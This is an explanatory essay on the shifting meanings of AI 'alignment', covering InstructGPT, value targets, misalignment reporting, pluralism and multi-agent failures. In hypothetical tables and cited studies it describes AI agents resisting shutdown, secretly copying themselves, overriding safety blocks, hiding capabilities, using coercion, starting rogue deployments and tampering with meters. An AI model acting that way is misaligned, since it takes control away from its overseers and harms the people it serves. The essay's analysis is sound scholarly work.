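3. The researchers trained the first model to write answers that earned high scores from the reward model.

The reward model estimates the chance that a person prefers one answer to another from the difference in their scores. If the first answer scores *a* and the second scores *b*, that chance is 1/(1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)). Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance, and scores of 4 and 1 give 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible.

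The third step also penalized the model for straying too far from the one produced by the first step. Without this penalty, the model might find bad answers that scored well, much as the customer support system could earn points by hiding its "reopen" button.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. When the researchers added examples to GPT-3's prompt, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model presumably contained much less knowledge, so this is good evidence that a model's usefulness depends on more than its underlying ability.

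Alignment also took little computing power. Training the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for the original GPT-3. A company could now improve its product more by aligning its model than by making it a hundred times larger.

But the experiment did not measure alignment as Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, had defined it, because the contractors judged answers and could not see what the model was trying to do. They had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the users meant. Many had also supplied the training data, though those who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

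According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, AI researchers began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what we want, as distinct from getting them to *want* to do what we want. A model can fail to do what we want just because it doesn't know how. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) complained that the field had moved from working on human extinction to "building a product that people will pay for". Ouyang and colleagues reasonably defended working on real products because it showed them which techniques succeeded. They acknowledged that this approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

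The word's reputation changed too. In the companion blog post, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a researcher recalls writing in a 2021 thesis that "alignment" was more specific to extinction risk than "safety". About five years later, a colleague told the researcher, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

### What Rosa's agent should buy

InstructGPT also illustrates the difference between intent alignment and value alignment. It was better than GPT-3 at doing what users intended, whether or not that was good. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked for respectful text, but much more when they asked for toxic text.

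Suppose that during an orange shortage, Rosa tells her agent to buy every orange in town so she can resell them at triple the price. An intent-aligned agent would try to do it, but a value-aligned agent might refuse if the values it is aligned with include leaving some for the neighbours.

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* suggests that intent alignment may be enough for a tool such as a translation app, which acts only when asked. It is less adequate for an agent that acts on its own initiative. If Rosa gives her agent a bank card and lets it decide what the household needs, it will make many choices about things she has never considered, where she has no intention for it to follow.

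Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, made finer distinctions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), listing six things an AI system could align with and finding problems with each. To compare them, suppose Rosa asks her agent for "the cheapest fruit in the shop". The cheapest fruit is rotten. The cheapest edible fruit is grapefruit, which she doesn't know reacts badly with her medicine. She usually ends up having chocolate instead of fruit. The shop's website also has a fault that lets customers check out without paying.

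| Target | What the agent orders | Gabriel's objection to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Rotten fruit | People don't want an agent to take them so literally |
| Expressed intentions | Fresh grapefruit | Intentions can be misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences, meaning what her behaviour shows she prefers | Chocolate | People often choose things that are bad for them |
| Informed preferences, meaning what she would want if rational and informed | Oranges and chocolate, since she knows chocolate is bad for her teeth and still wants it | Informed people can still want to harm themselves or others |
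| Interests, meaning what is objectively best for her | Oranges, without paying | Something can benefit a person who has no right to it |
| Values, meaning what the agent morally ought to do | Oranges and chocolate, and it pays for them | Someone has to choose the values |

The last order assumes values that let adults choose their own treats but forbid cheating a shop. Gabriel favoured values partly because they can combine several of the other targets, giving people some control within moral limits. His objection to values raises the question of whose values should count. The other targets avoid this question only while the agent serves one person.

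Researchers often used "intentions", "preferences", "instructions" and "values" interchangeably, according to a review of more than 400 papers in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024). InstructGPT was supposed to follow users' intentions, but its training relied on contractors' preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observed that developers still relied heavily on preferences, including those inferred from clicks, despite an emerging consensus that preferences were not enough.

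Shen and colleagues also widened the word by proposing that researchers study "aligning humans to AI", meaning helping people to understand, criticise and adapt to AI systems. Rosa would be doing this if she learned to write clearer shopping lists, or to notice when her agent was wasting money. These skills are useful, but this use of "alignment" brings back the idea that both sides adjust to each other, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI had hoped to avoid by dropping "value" from the field's name.

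### Aiming a system and choosing its goal

The forum post *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposed replacing the word with two new ones. "Aimability" means getting an AI system to do what its developer or user intends, whether or not that is good. "Goalcraft" means working out which goals lead to the best outcomes. Rosa's agent is aimable if it buys oranges when she wants oranges. Working out whether she would be better off with oranges, chocolate or a smaller grocery bill is goalcraft.

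The post reported that Twitter polls on what "alignment" meant had split "relatively evenly" between the two meanings. It gave no figures, and people who answer a Twitter poll may not be typical of AI researchers, so the polls show that respondents used both meanings but not how common each was in the field. The post also argued that researchers neglected goalcraft partly because they had no word for it. That may be part of the reason, but goalcraft is also harder to measure and more likely to start a political argument, and a new name would not change that.

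The proposal assumes that people can work on the two problems mostly separately, as an engineer can design a car's engine without knowing where the driver wants to go. Gabriel had already questioned a similar idea, which he called the "simple thesis", that researchers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning trains systems to maximise a score, and he was concerned that this suits moral theories that maximise something, such as total happiness, better than theories based on rights.

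For example, suppose Rosa's agent earns 1 point for every dollar it saves and loses 50 points for exploiting a fault in a shop's checkout. It will pay for a $40 order but exploit the fault on a $60 one, since that earns 60 points and loses only 50. If the penalty is raised to 1,000 points, the agent will still cheat on orders above $1,000. If the shop has a right not to be cheated, the size of the order shouldn't matter.

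This objection looks weaker now that developers can tell a language model never to exploit checkout faults. But the model learns to follow such instructions through training, which often uses scores, so the choice of training method may still make some values easier to instil than others.

### Six problems with one name

Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, made a broader criticism on behalf of the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit concerned with how AI affects institutions. Grietzer found at least six different problems that people called "the alignment problem". Rosa's agent could solve some and fail at others:

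| Problem | How it might arise with the shopping agent |
|---|---|
| Preventing AI agents from taking over | The agent resists when Rosa tries to switch it off |
| Making AI reasoning intelligible | Nobody can tell why it chose a particular shop |
| Performing the specified task well | It forgets the oranges |
| Preserving human agency | Rosa loses the ability to manage her own budget |
| Teaching AI what humans value | It never learns that she cares about animal welfare |
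| Producing good outcomes for society | Millions of agents choose the same supermarket, and small shops close |

Grietzer argued that talking about a single alignment problem encourages people to assume that solving one of the problems the term covers would solve the rest. Grietzer was mainly criticizing the view, associated with a Berkeley research group in the late 2010s, that the central task was to teach AI systems what humans value.

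Grietzer objected that people can be good friends without fully knowing each other's values, so an AI may not need complete knowledge of human values to be safe. Such knowledge may not be enough either, because a system can understand what people value without caring about it. Even if an agent did care, its behaviour would also depend on the software around it, and competition might favour agents that served companies' profits at the public's expense. In the last row of the table, every agent does as its owner wishes, but the result may be one that few of the owners wanted.

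These are good reasons not to treat progress on one problem as progress on all six, but weaker reasons to give up the word. A commenter on Grietzer's essay compared "alignment" with "ethics", which covers everything from rules for allocating donated organs to whether moral claims can be true. Saying that someone studies ethics doesn't specify which of these questions they work on, but it is still more informative than saying they study philosophy. A broad name also helps researchers discuss how their problems are related. For example, tools for understanding a system's reasoning might help them detect an agent planning to resist being switched off.

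Someone replying to that comment agreed that a name for the whole family would be useful but worried that people would talk past each other, citing a machine learning workshop where "alignment" mostly meant making systems reliable at their tasks. It seems sensible to keep the broad word as the name of the field and use a narrower term for results. "I work on alignment" is about as informative as "I study ethics", but "we improved alignment" could mean that an agent makes fewer mistakes, such as forgetting oranges, or that it is less likely to resist being switched off.

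### A conference track with eight topics

AAAI (2025), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, used the broad meaning when it announced a special track on AI alignment for its January 2026 conference in Singapore. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had compared AI rewards with incomplete contracts, was one of the three chairs. The call for papers listed eight topics:

- value alignment and reward modelling
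- scalable oversight and control, meaning how to supervise increasingly capable systems
- robustness and security
- interpretability
- governance
- superintelligence
- evaluation
- participation, meaning how to involve affected communities in choosing the values

Someone designing a reward model and someone drafting regulations could therefore both submit papers on "alignment", though their work might have little else in common. The list also covers both sides of the earlier distinction, since reward modelling is about aiming a system at a goal and participation is about choosing the goal.

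The programme was just as varied. AAAI's *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025) lists a session on preference-based methods with one talk on text-to-image systems and another on aligning AI systems' visual attention with people's when anticipating accidents. AAAI asked reviewers whether each paper addressed a problem central to developing safe and secure AI aligned with human values. Papers using the word in almost any of the senses above could meet that standard.

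### When to call a system misaligned

A company that reports misalignment has to decide what counts as misalignment, while conference organisers can leave the word vague. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a system for disclosing cases, along with six initial reports of what the company called "unexpected or concerning model behavior".

OpenAI also uses the word for much smaller problems. On its alignment blog, it described using AI to search millions of conversations for violations of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It called the problems it found "misalignments". By this standard, Rosa's agent could be misaligned just for giving an answer that broke one of OpenAI's guidelines on tone.

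*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a paper on AI in government agencies, uses a narrower definition. It calls a model misaligned if its goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what its developers or deployers intended, so a sincere mistake would not count.

Goals are hard to observe, so evaluators often look for unauthorised behaviour instead. The nonprofit METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed "misalignment risks" from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It did not try to score how aligned the agents were. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made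 them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

Other rules depend on how much damage an AI system does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, defines systemic risk to include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This is not a definition of misalignment, but it is another way to decide which events deserve attention, and it gives different answers. Suppose a supermarket chain uses the same kind of agent as Rosa:

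| Event | Unauthorised behaviour? | More than 50 deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an order and buys apples instead of oranges | No | No |
| The agent secretly copies itself to another server so it can keep comparing prices | Yes | No |
| A supplier labels poisonous fruit as safe, the agent orders it as instructed, and 60 people die | No | Yes |
| The agent overrides a safety block to order the fruit, and 60 people die | Yes | Yes |

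Looking for unauthorised behaviour can reveal a dangerous system before anyone gets hurt, as in the second row. But it misses the third row, where the agent did as it was told and the fault lay with the supplier. Counting deaths catches that case if the agent's order qualifies as a material contribution, but only after people have died. It also doesn't show whether to retrain the agent or change the supplier.

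An incident in 2026 showed the gap between the two approaches. AI agents had filled a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed its role. The Next Web noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the European code of practice OpenAI had signed set reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the incident did not fit neatly into either category. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour.

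A model that breaks a rule may have made an ordinary mistake, or it may have understood that it was in conflict with its operator and still pursued its own goal through an unauthorised channel. Anthropic draws this distinction on its Alignment Science Blog, and it is close to Christiano's distinction between the two agents that bought apples. To tell which happened, Anthropic's researchers look at what the model appeared to believe, what else it could have done, how it behaved in similar tests and what it wrote in its reasoning. They treat the reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

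In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno warned against confusing a model that knowingly breaks a rule in one test with a model that has a lasting goal of its own. Models in staged tests had hidden their capabilities, resisted correction and used coercion, but studies had not shown that any publicly deployed model had a lasting goal incompatible with human safety or control.

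Whether an action is "unauthorised" also depends on who can give permission. Suppose Rosa allows her agent to use the family's savings for a bulk order of oranges, but her husband, who owns the account jointly, has told it not to. If the agent places the order, no test of the agent can settle whether it is misaligned until the couple agree on who decides.

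## 2018 to 2026: debates that mix conflict among people with faults in AI

Rosa and her husband can probably agree on who controls their savings by talking it over, but the millions of people who use the same chatbot can't settle their conflicts that way. Some writers have concluded that AI cannot be aligned at all, or that the real alignment problem lies in companies, markets or politics. They are usually partly right, but they often treat conflict among people as a fault in AI, or the reverse. The two diagnostic questions help tell these apart: would the harm remain if the people agreed and shared what they knew, and would it remain if the AI did what its instructor meant?

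### Aligned to whom?

Suppose an AI system controls the heating in a building with ten flats. Five households want 18°C because they are short of money, and five want 22°C. Each household is comfortable only within one degree of the temperature it wants. The system satisfies five households if it sets the heating to 18°C or 22°C, but none if it chooses the average, 20°C.

LaCroix makes the general argument that the set of values people all share shrinks as more people are included, until almost nothing is left. The values that remain, such as fairness, are too vague to determine what a system should do. He concludes that nobody can align AI with "the values of humanity" in any useful detail.

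The difficulty is real, but it has little to do with AI, since a caretaker turning a dial by hand would get the same complaints. The problem would go away if the households agreed on a temperature, whereas at least five households would still be uncomfortable if the system did exactly what the building's manager meant. This is therefore a coordination failure. "People disagree, so AI cannot be aligned" is true if alignment means satisfying everybody, but it does not follow if alignment means doing what an instructor intends, because a system can do that even when other people disagree.

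Training methods can add a second failure. Suppose the manager wants to make as many households comfortable as possible, but the engineers train the system to minimise the average squared distance from each household's preferred temperature. That average is 4 at 20°C and 8 at 18°C or 22°C, so the system chooses 20°C and nobody is comfortable. The households still disagree, but the engineers have also misstated the manager's goal. LaCroix makes a similar complaint about training on human feedback, which usually fits a model to average preferences and obscures differences between groups.

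Pluralistic alignment is the name for methods that try to represent these differences. LaCroix's examples include jury learning, which keeps each evaluator's judgement as a separate input, and the "Habermas Machine", which imitates a debate in which people hear competing views and revise their own. Other methods treat a range of views as acceptable instead of looking for one best answer.

Pluralism is easiest when a system can give different people different results. A chatbot can set out several views on a disputed question, and the heating system could warm each flat separately if every radiator had its own valve. But the building has one boiler, and the households have to decide together whether to replace it. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, discuss a similar shared decision, in which planners, developers, campaigners and residents negotiate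 over a city's land. They want AI systems to model such negotiations but acknowledge that combining people's values is more than an optimisation problem.

### Agreeing on a procedure

People who disagree about values may still accept the same way of making a decision. Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task was to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, and that nobody needed to identify the true ones. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops this into an account of alignment. It argues that neither human intentions nor the standard "helpful, honest and harmless" gives enough guidance to systems that affect many parties, and proposes aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process instead.

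*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) examines one such process, based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. In the apartment building, one rule might keep nine flats at 22°C and leave a corner flat at 14°C, for an average of 21.2°C. Another might keep every flat at 20°C. A tenant who knows that she lives in one of the nine may prefer the first rule. If she doesn't know which flat will be hers, she has to consider the one in ten chance of getting the cold one. The procedure removes her bias towards her own flat, but a tenant willing to take that risk could still choose the first rule, so some disagreement may remain.

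Someone also has to apply the rule, because "Keep every flat comfortable without wasting energy" doesn't settle what to do when a tenant opens a window in January. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) points to evidence that in a substantial share of the cases people label for training, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer. Some of a model's choices in such cases appear only in the answers it writes after release, so an audit that uses answers from other sources can miss them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who label training data with judges, who also interpret general rules, and argues that the labellers have too much discretion and too little scrutiny. Even if people vote fairly on the principles, the contractors who label the data could therefore still make many of the decisions.

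Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, would rather make AI answerable to the people it affects than involve more of them in training it. They take unelected officials as their model. People generally accept decisions by public health officials because elected bodies oversee them and because the officials can give reasons that others can challenge. For the heating system, this might mean that a cold tenant can demand an explanation and appeal the decision. Appeals are also useful in practice because they can expose either an unfair rule or a faulty sensor.

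Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, finds the fair-process answer more plausible than a search for one correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is still progress, since people who will never agree about religion often accept the result of the same election. Gabriel and Keeling explain well who should decide what a system does, but LaCroix's objection is harder to answer. Even a perfectly fair process can't ensure that engineers translate the result correctly into a working system, or that anyone can check whether they did.

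### Whether companies are the ones that need aligning

A more political argument is that the companies controlling AI are already misaligned. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 paper by D. Leggett that described corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". Leggett pointed out that companies have many of the legal rights of people, including the right to fund political activity in the United States, but lack the morality that restrains people. Where regulation is weak, the law can oblige a company to harm the public if that serves its shareholders.

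The comparison between companies and AI systems works well up to a point. A company pursues profit, which only partly reflects what people want from it, and it can resist correction. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing government policy and public attitudes. An AI system would be doing something similar if it pursued the wrong goal and argued persuasively against being retrained.

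Suppose the landlord pays for the heating and tells the system to keep the bills down, knowing that the tenants will be cold. The system does what the landlord meant, so making it more obedient would change nothing. A fair agreement between the landlord and the tenants would solve the problem. This is a coordination failure, and critics of companies are right that engineers can't fix it.

Now suppose the tenants buy the building and run it as a cooperative. They want every flat at 20°C, but the engineers reward the heating system for the reading on a single thermostat in the hall, so it heats the hall and leaves the flats cold. The tenants agree on what they want and no landlord is overruling them, so this is a specification failure, and it could have happened under any owner. Changing the owner of an AI system changes whose instructions it receives but not how well it follows them, so "align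 the companies, not the machines" is a false choice.

Companies also differ from AI systems in ways that affect the remedies. A company consists of people who understand what it is doing and can leak, strike or resign. Its managers want to avoid fines and prison, but such penalties are hard to apply to a machine, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conceded. If Jensen and Meckling were right that a firm has no intentions of its own, a regulator has to change the incentives of particular people within it. These differences matter less as a company replaces its staff with AI.

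### Competition without a culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagined what might happen if many companies did this at once. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors share the world. A "robust agent-agnostic process" tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, they catch up again, and it doesn't matter who walks in front.

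Critch's main story goes roughly like this:

1. Technology firms sell software that manages staff better than human managers do. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else.
3. They switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Because the companies also sell people cheap goods, it is hard to prove in court that they do harm.
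4. People eventually realise that the companies are not serving them, but by then they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out.

In other versions, software replaces engineers before managers, or the banks automate too and countries with loose rules attract the most business. Every version ends the same way because the competitive pressure to produce is the same. Critch proposed two kinds of remedy: reducing the competition, and giving each AI system strong preferences against pushing people aside. Critch thought both were valuable and arguably necessary.

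Paul Christiano, who defined alignment by what a system is trying to do, thought the story contained ordinary misaligned AI, because an AI trying to serve a company's shareholders would not use up the air they breathe. He also thought that human-friendly companies would lose ground to competitors only slowly. He estimated that if the average saver reinvests 99% of their income and one person reinvests 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is smaller than he estimated, at about 31%, because that person's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900.

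Critch replied with a story in which a board of directors at first checks regularly that its automated chief executive is doing what the board wants. The checks slow the company down, so the board orders fewer of them, while wishing that all the other boards would stop reducing theirs. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its board happy while drifting further from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment.

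The story begins as a coordination failure. Each board knowingly accepts more mistakes in return for speed, its system obeys, and an agreement among the boards would prevent the harm. By the end, the systems are destroying things the boards need to stay alive, which no board had in mind when it asked for speed. Either an agreement to keep the checks or systems that did what their boards meant would have prevented this. The later part therefore involves both a coordination failure and a fault in the AI systems, and Critch and Christiano each concentrated on one of them.

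Another participant argued that a few governments could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn those governments' leaders that they too were going to die. If so, progress on specification would also make coordination easier. But governments that receive an accurate warning can still fail to agree on who should slow down first.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a less dramatic version that requires no such mistake. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and AI could reduce every state's dependence on its citizens in the same way.

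The landlord might face the same change of incentives. A tenant pays $1,200 a month for a flat that costs $200 to heat, so the landlord has a good reason to keep it warm. A computing company then offers $3,000 a month for the flat and needs no heating. The landlord's AI system correctly judges what the landlord wants and recommends taking the offer. If thousands of landlords accept such offers while other AI systems take over the tenants' jobs, the tenants may end up with nowhere to live, even though every system has done what its owner wanted.

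By the two diagnostic questions, this is a coordination failure. Kulveit and colleagues call it misalignment because they define alignment, for both AI systems and societies, as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. They distinguish the two problems, stating that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough. But nobody wrote down a goal for the economy, so a reader who takes "misaligned economy" in the engineering sense will look for a faulty instruction that doesn't exist.

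These problems are hard to fix because one fix can undermine another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and supports the tenants, the tenants come to rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Countries that limit AI may also lose power to countries that don't.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that their feedback loops only make things worse and leave out how people organise, protest and change their minds. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. He also expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

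This is a fair criticism of any forecast that only extends current trends. However, Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and culture. Jedlička offers his historical analogies mainly as illustrations, so they make resistance plausible but don't show that it would be strong enough.

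### Strangers who trade

Some optimists in online debates about AI safety argue that humans are misaligned with one another too, and society still works. A cook who doesn't share a diner's values still makes dinner for the money. In the same way, they argue, an AI system that cared only about paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. It would have little reason to steal or go to war, because theft is risky and war is wasteful. It might even defend the property of the weak, since newer systems would one day make it weak too.

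The optimists are right that people can benefit from an AI system that doesn't share all their values, just as diners benefit from cooks whose goals differ from theirs. But this argument changes the meaning of "misaligned", which engineers use for a system that isn't pursuing the goal they tried to give it. The diner never tried to give the cook a goal. That cooks and diners get along is evidence that people can solve coordination problems, but it isn't evidence that faults in AI are harmless.

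Trade also depends on each side's ability to hold the other to its bargain. Suppose the tenants hire an AI contractor that cares only about money. It earns $100 a week for heating the building honestly, or $150 if it tampers with the meters, minus a $500 fine if the tenants catch it. If they catch it one time in five, tampering earns an average of 150 − 500/5 = $50, so the contractor stays honest. If it becomes clever enough that they catch it only one time in 20, tampering earns an average of 150 − 500/20 = $125. The contractor then cheats because the tenants have lost some of their power over it, even though its goal and the law are the same as before.

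Critics of the optimists argue that people in society mostly have comparable power and similar needs, and that where the difference is large, as between people and farm animals, the stronger side does not trade. The optimists answer that animals can't sign contracts, and that frail pensioners and small countries usually keep their property even though others could take it.

Those examples are less reassuring than they look, because pensioners have votes and relatives, and most younger people expect to grow old. According to Kulveit and colleagues, even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces. If advanced AI removes that need, the peaceful record of human societies may be a poor guide to the future. AI systems might still keep their bargains with one another, but that wouldn't necessarily protect people, just as slave owners enforced contracts among themselves for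 centuries without protecting the people they enslaved.

This debate therefore combines a mistake about a word with a real question about cases that involve both conflict among people and faults in AI. When the contractor cheats, it could have prevented the harm either by keeping an agreement or by doing what the tenants meant.

### LaCroix's three axes

LaCroix doubts that anyone can treat alignment as an engineering problem and leave the politics to somebody else. He describes it as a principal-agent problem that can go wrong along three "axes":

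| Axis | What goes wrong | In the apartment building |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The measure a system optimises is a poor substitute for the real goal | The system keeps only the hall at 20°C |
| Information | People can't check, understand or predict what the system does | Tenants can't see the temperature records, and engineers don't know how the system will behave in a severe frost |
| Principals | The people whose interests are at stake want different things | The landlord wants low bills and the tenants want warmth |

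The information axis covers three problems that economists distinguish. Sometimes nobody can verify whether the agent did what it was supposed to do. Sometimes the principal can't observe the agent's actions (moral hazard) or can't judge the agent's abilities before hiring it (adverse selection).

On the principals axis, LaCroix separates "shareholders" from "stakeholders". Shareholders, in his unusually broad sense, are everyone directly involved in making, running or profiting from a system, including its users and regulators. Stakeholders are the people it affects. The worst cases arise when these are different people, because a system can then serve shareholders well at the expense of stakeholders.

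LaCroix also holds that an AI system, unlike a builder, has no values of its own, and he thinks a badly stated objective is therefore enough by itself to cause a principal-agent problem. Between people, different interests alone aren't enough, because a homeowner who knew everything her builder knew could in theory write a contract that solved the problem. The problem can also arise when their interests are identical, because a well-meaning builder may lack information.

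The distinction is useful, but it leaves out goals that nobody stated, such as the one the coin-collecting system learned. LaCroix puts such failures on the information axis because the designers can't see inside the system. But even if they could see the wrong goal, they would still have to retrain the system to remove it.

The information axis also includes cases in which a company hides what it knows from the public. This is a coordination failure, which a disclosure law might fix without any change to the AI. So LaCroix's objectives axis corresponds fairly well to specification failures and his principals axis to coordination failures, while his information axis includes both.

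His example of predictive policing shows why he thinks the axes interact. A police department wants to reduce crime, but its system predicts crime from past arrests, which depend partly on where officers patrol. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the first has 51 recorded arrests and the second has 49. Each day the system sends a patrol to the district with more arrests, and the patrol makes one arrest. After 100 days the first district has 151 arrests and the second still has 49, so the first appears to have about three times as much crime.

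The department chose a bad measure, which is a specification failure. Residents of the first district could have told it that officers were always there, but they had little say in the system, which is a coordination failure. Fixing either failure might have broken the loop. The case mixes both kinds, and LaCroix is right that a department looking only for a better algorithm would miss the coordination failure.

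But he overstates his conclusion when he calls alignment primarily a socio-political problem. He himself argues that progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on another. If so, neither better government nor a better objective can make up for the lack of the other. Alignment can also fail without any conflict among people, as when a woman who lives alone puts her thermostat in the wrong room.

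LaCroix also claims that for sufficiently complex goals, measuring misalignment is impossible in principle. He reasons that if we could reliably measure the gap between a system's objective and the true goal, we could use that measure to write a better objective. But a good measure may be too slow or expensive for training. For example, monthly reports from tenants on whether they have been cold are a decent test of a heating system, even if the system needs thousands of readings a day to learn from.

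### Großmann's three claims

Großmann makes a broader case against expecting alignment to deliver safety. He claims that alignment is ill-defined, that it is not solvable in general, and that it would not be sufficient even if someone solved it. Some steps in his argument concern specification or learning, while others concern society:

| Claim | Step | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ill-defined | People's values conflict | Society |
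| Ill-defined | Observers can reinterpret what someone intended after seeing the result | Specification |
| Ill-defined | Using AI can change the values people judge it by | Both |
| Not solvable | Training rewards an imperfect substitute for the goal | Specification |
| Not solvable | A system can learn a different goal from the one in its training | Learning |
| Not solvable | No general method can check every system in every situation | Assurance |
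| Not sufficient | Systems that are each aligned can cause harm together | Society |

On the first claim, Großmann warns against calling a system misaligned just because something bad happened. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2000. If transformers later did great harm, a judge who looked only at consequences would have to call that system misaligned, even though it had done what everyone wanted at the time. Großmann would judge a system by intentions that people fixed in advance, as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known. This rule is sensible, and it also shows that the first claim has limits, because alignment with an intention is reasonably well defined when people do fix that intention in advance.

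The second claim relies partly on mathematics. Computer scientists have proved that checking even simple properties of some neural networks can take an impractical amount of computation, and that no procedure can check every interesting property of every possible program. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results. The result about programs applies to ordinary software too, yet engineers routinely verify particular programs.

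These proofs also concern assurance, meaning grounds for believing that a system is aligned, rather than whether it is aligned. A heating system might keep every flat at the right temperature for fifty years even if nobody could have proved in advance that it would. Großmann's argument from the number of times people use AI is stronger. If a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in a million and writes 100 million answers a day, it gives 100 dangerous answers a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the answers are and how quickly someone can respond.

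Großmann's third claim, that "alignment does not compose", doesn't depend on the other two. He means that a group of aligned systems may not be aligned as a group. He cites experiments with teams of AI agents but concedes that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The principle is older than these experiments. It also applies to the prisoner's dilemma over data entry, in which both departments lost because each did what was best for itself.

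One of his examples involves public offices that rely on the time and effort of writing a letter to limit how many they receive. Suppose the council can read 200 objections a week to the landlord's plan to fill the building with computers. AI assistants make it easy to write one, so 20,000 arrive. Every assistant has done what its user asked, and every user had a legitimate reason to object, but the council can't find the few letters that contain new information. Retraining the assistants to follow instructions better would only make the letters more persuasive. The council could instead ask residents to sign joint objections, or publish the points it has already received so that people write only if they have something to add.

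## 2025 and 2026: teams of AI agents bring the two meanings together

The assistants that overwhelmed the council with letters worked for different people and never dealt with one another. By 2025, developers were also building teams of AI agents that share a task. Each agent is usually a language model with a written role, such as "project manager" or "coder", and sometimes tools. Dividing the work lets agents specialise and work at the same time, but it also causes problems that management scholars and software engineers had long studied in people, such as a manager forgetting to pass on a condition or a reviewer approving work without checking it. Researchers began to call these problems "misalignment" too, often when writing about models that developers had already trained to be aligned in the AI safety sense.

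*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, a 2025 position paper, separates the two senses more clearly than some other papers do. It discusses the alignment of objectives in one section and alignment with human values and preferences in another.

### A label for poor teamwork

Teams of agents often do little better on standard tests than one agent working alone. To find out why, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts study transcripts from more than 200 tasks, using seven popular frameworks for building such teams. ("LLM" stands for large language model.) The result was a list of 14 kinds of failure, which an AI model then used to label 1,642 transcripts:

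| Category | Share of failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
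| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The failures in the middle row can happen without any agent having bad values. Suppose a team of agents is booking a trip. The flight agent knows that the traveller lands at 11 pm but doesn't mention it. The hotel agent doesn't ask about the arrival time and picks a hotel whose front desk closes at 10 pm. Both agents are trying to get the traveller a bed, so better values would not help. *ToMAS* (2026), a test of how well agents understand one another, similarly describes the category as failures to keep track of other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions.

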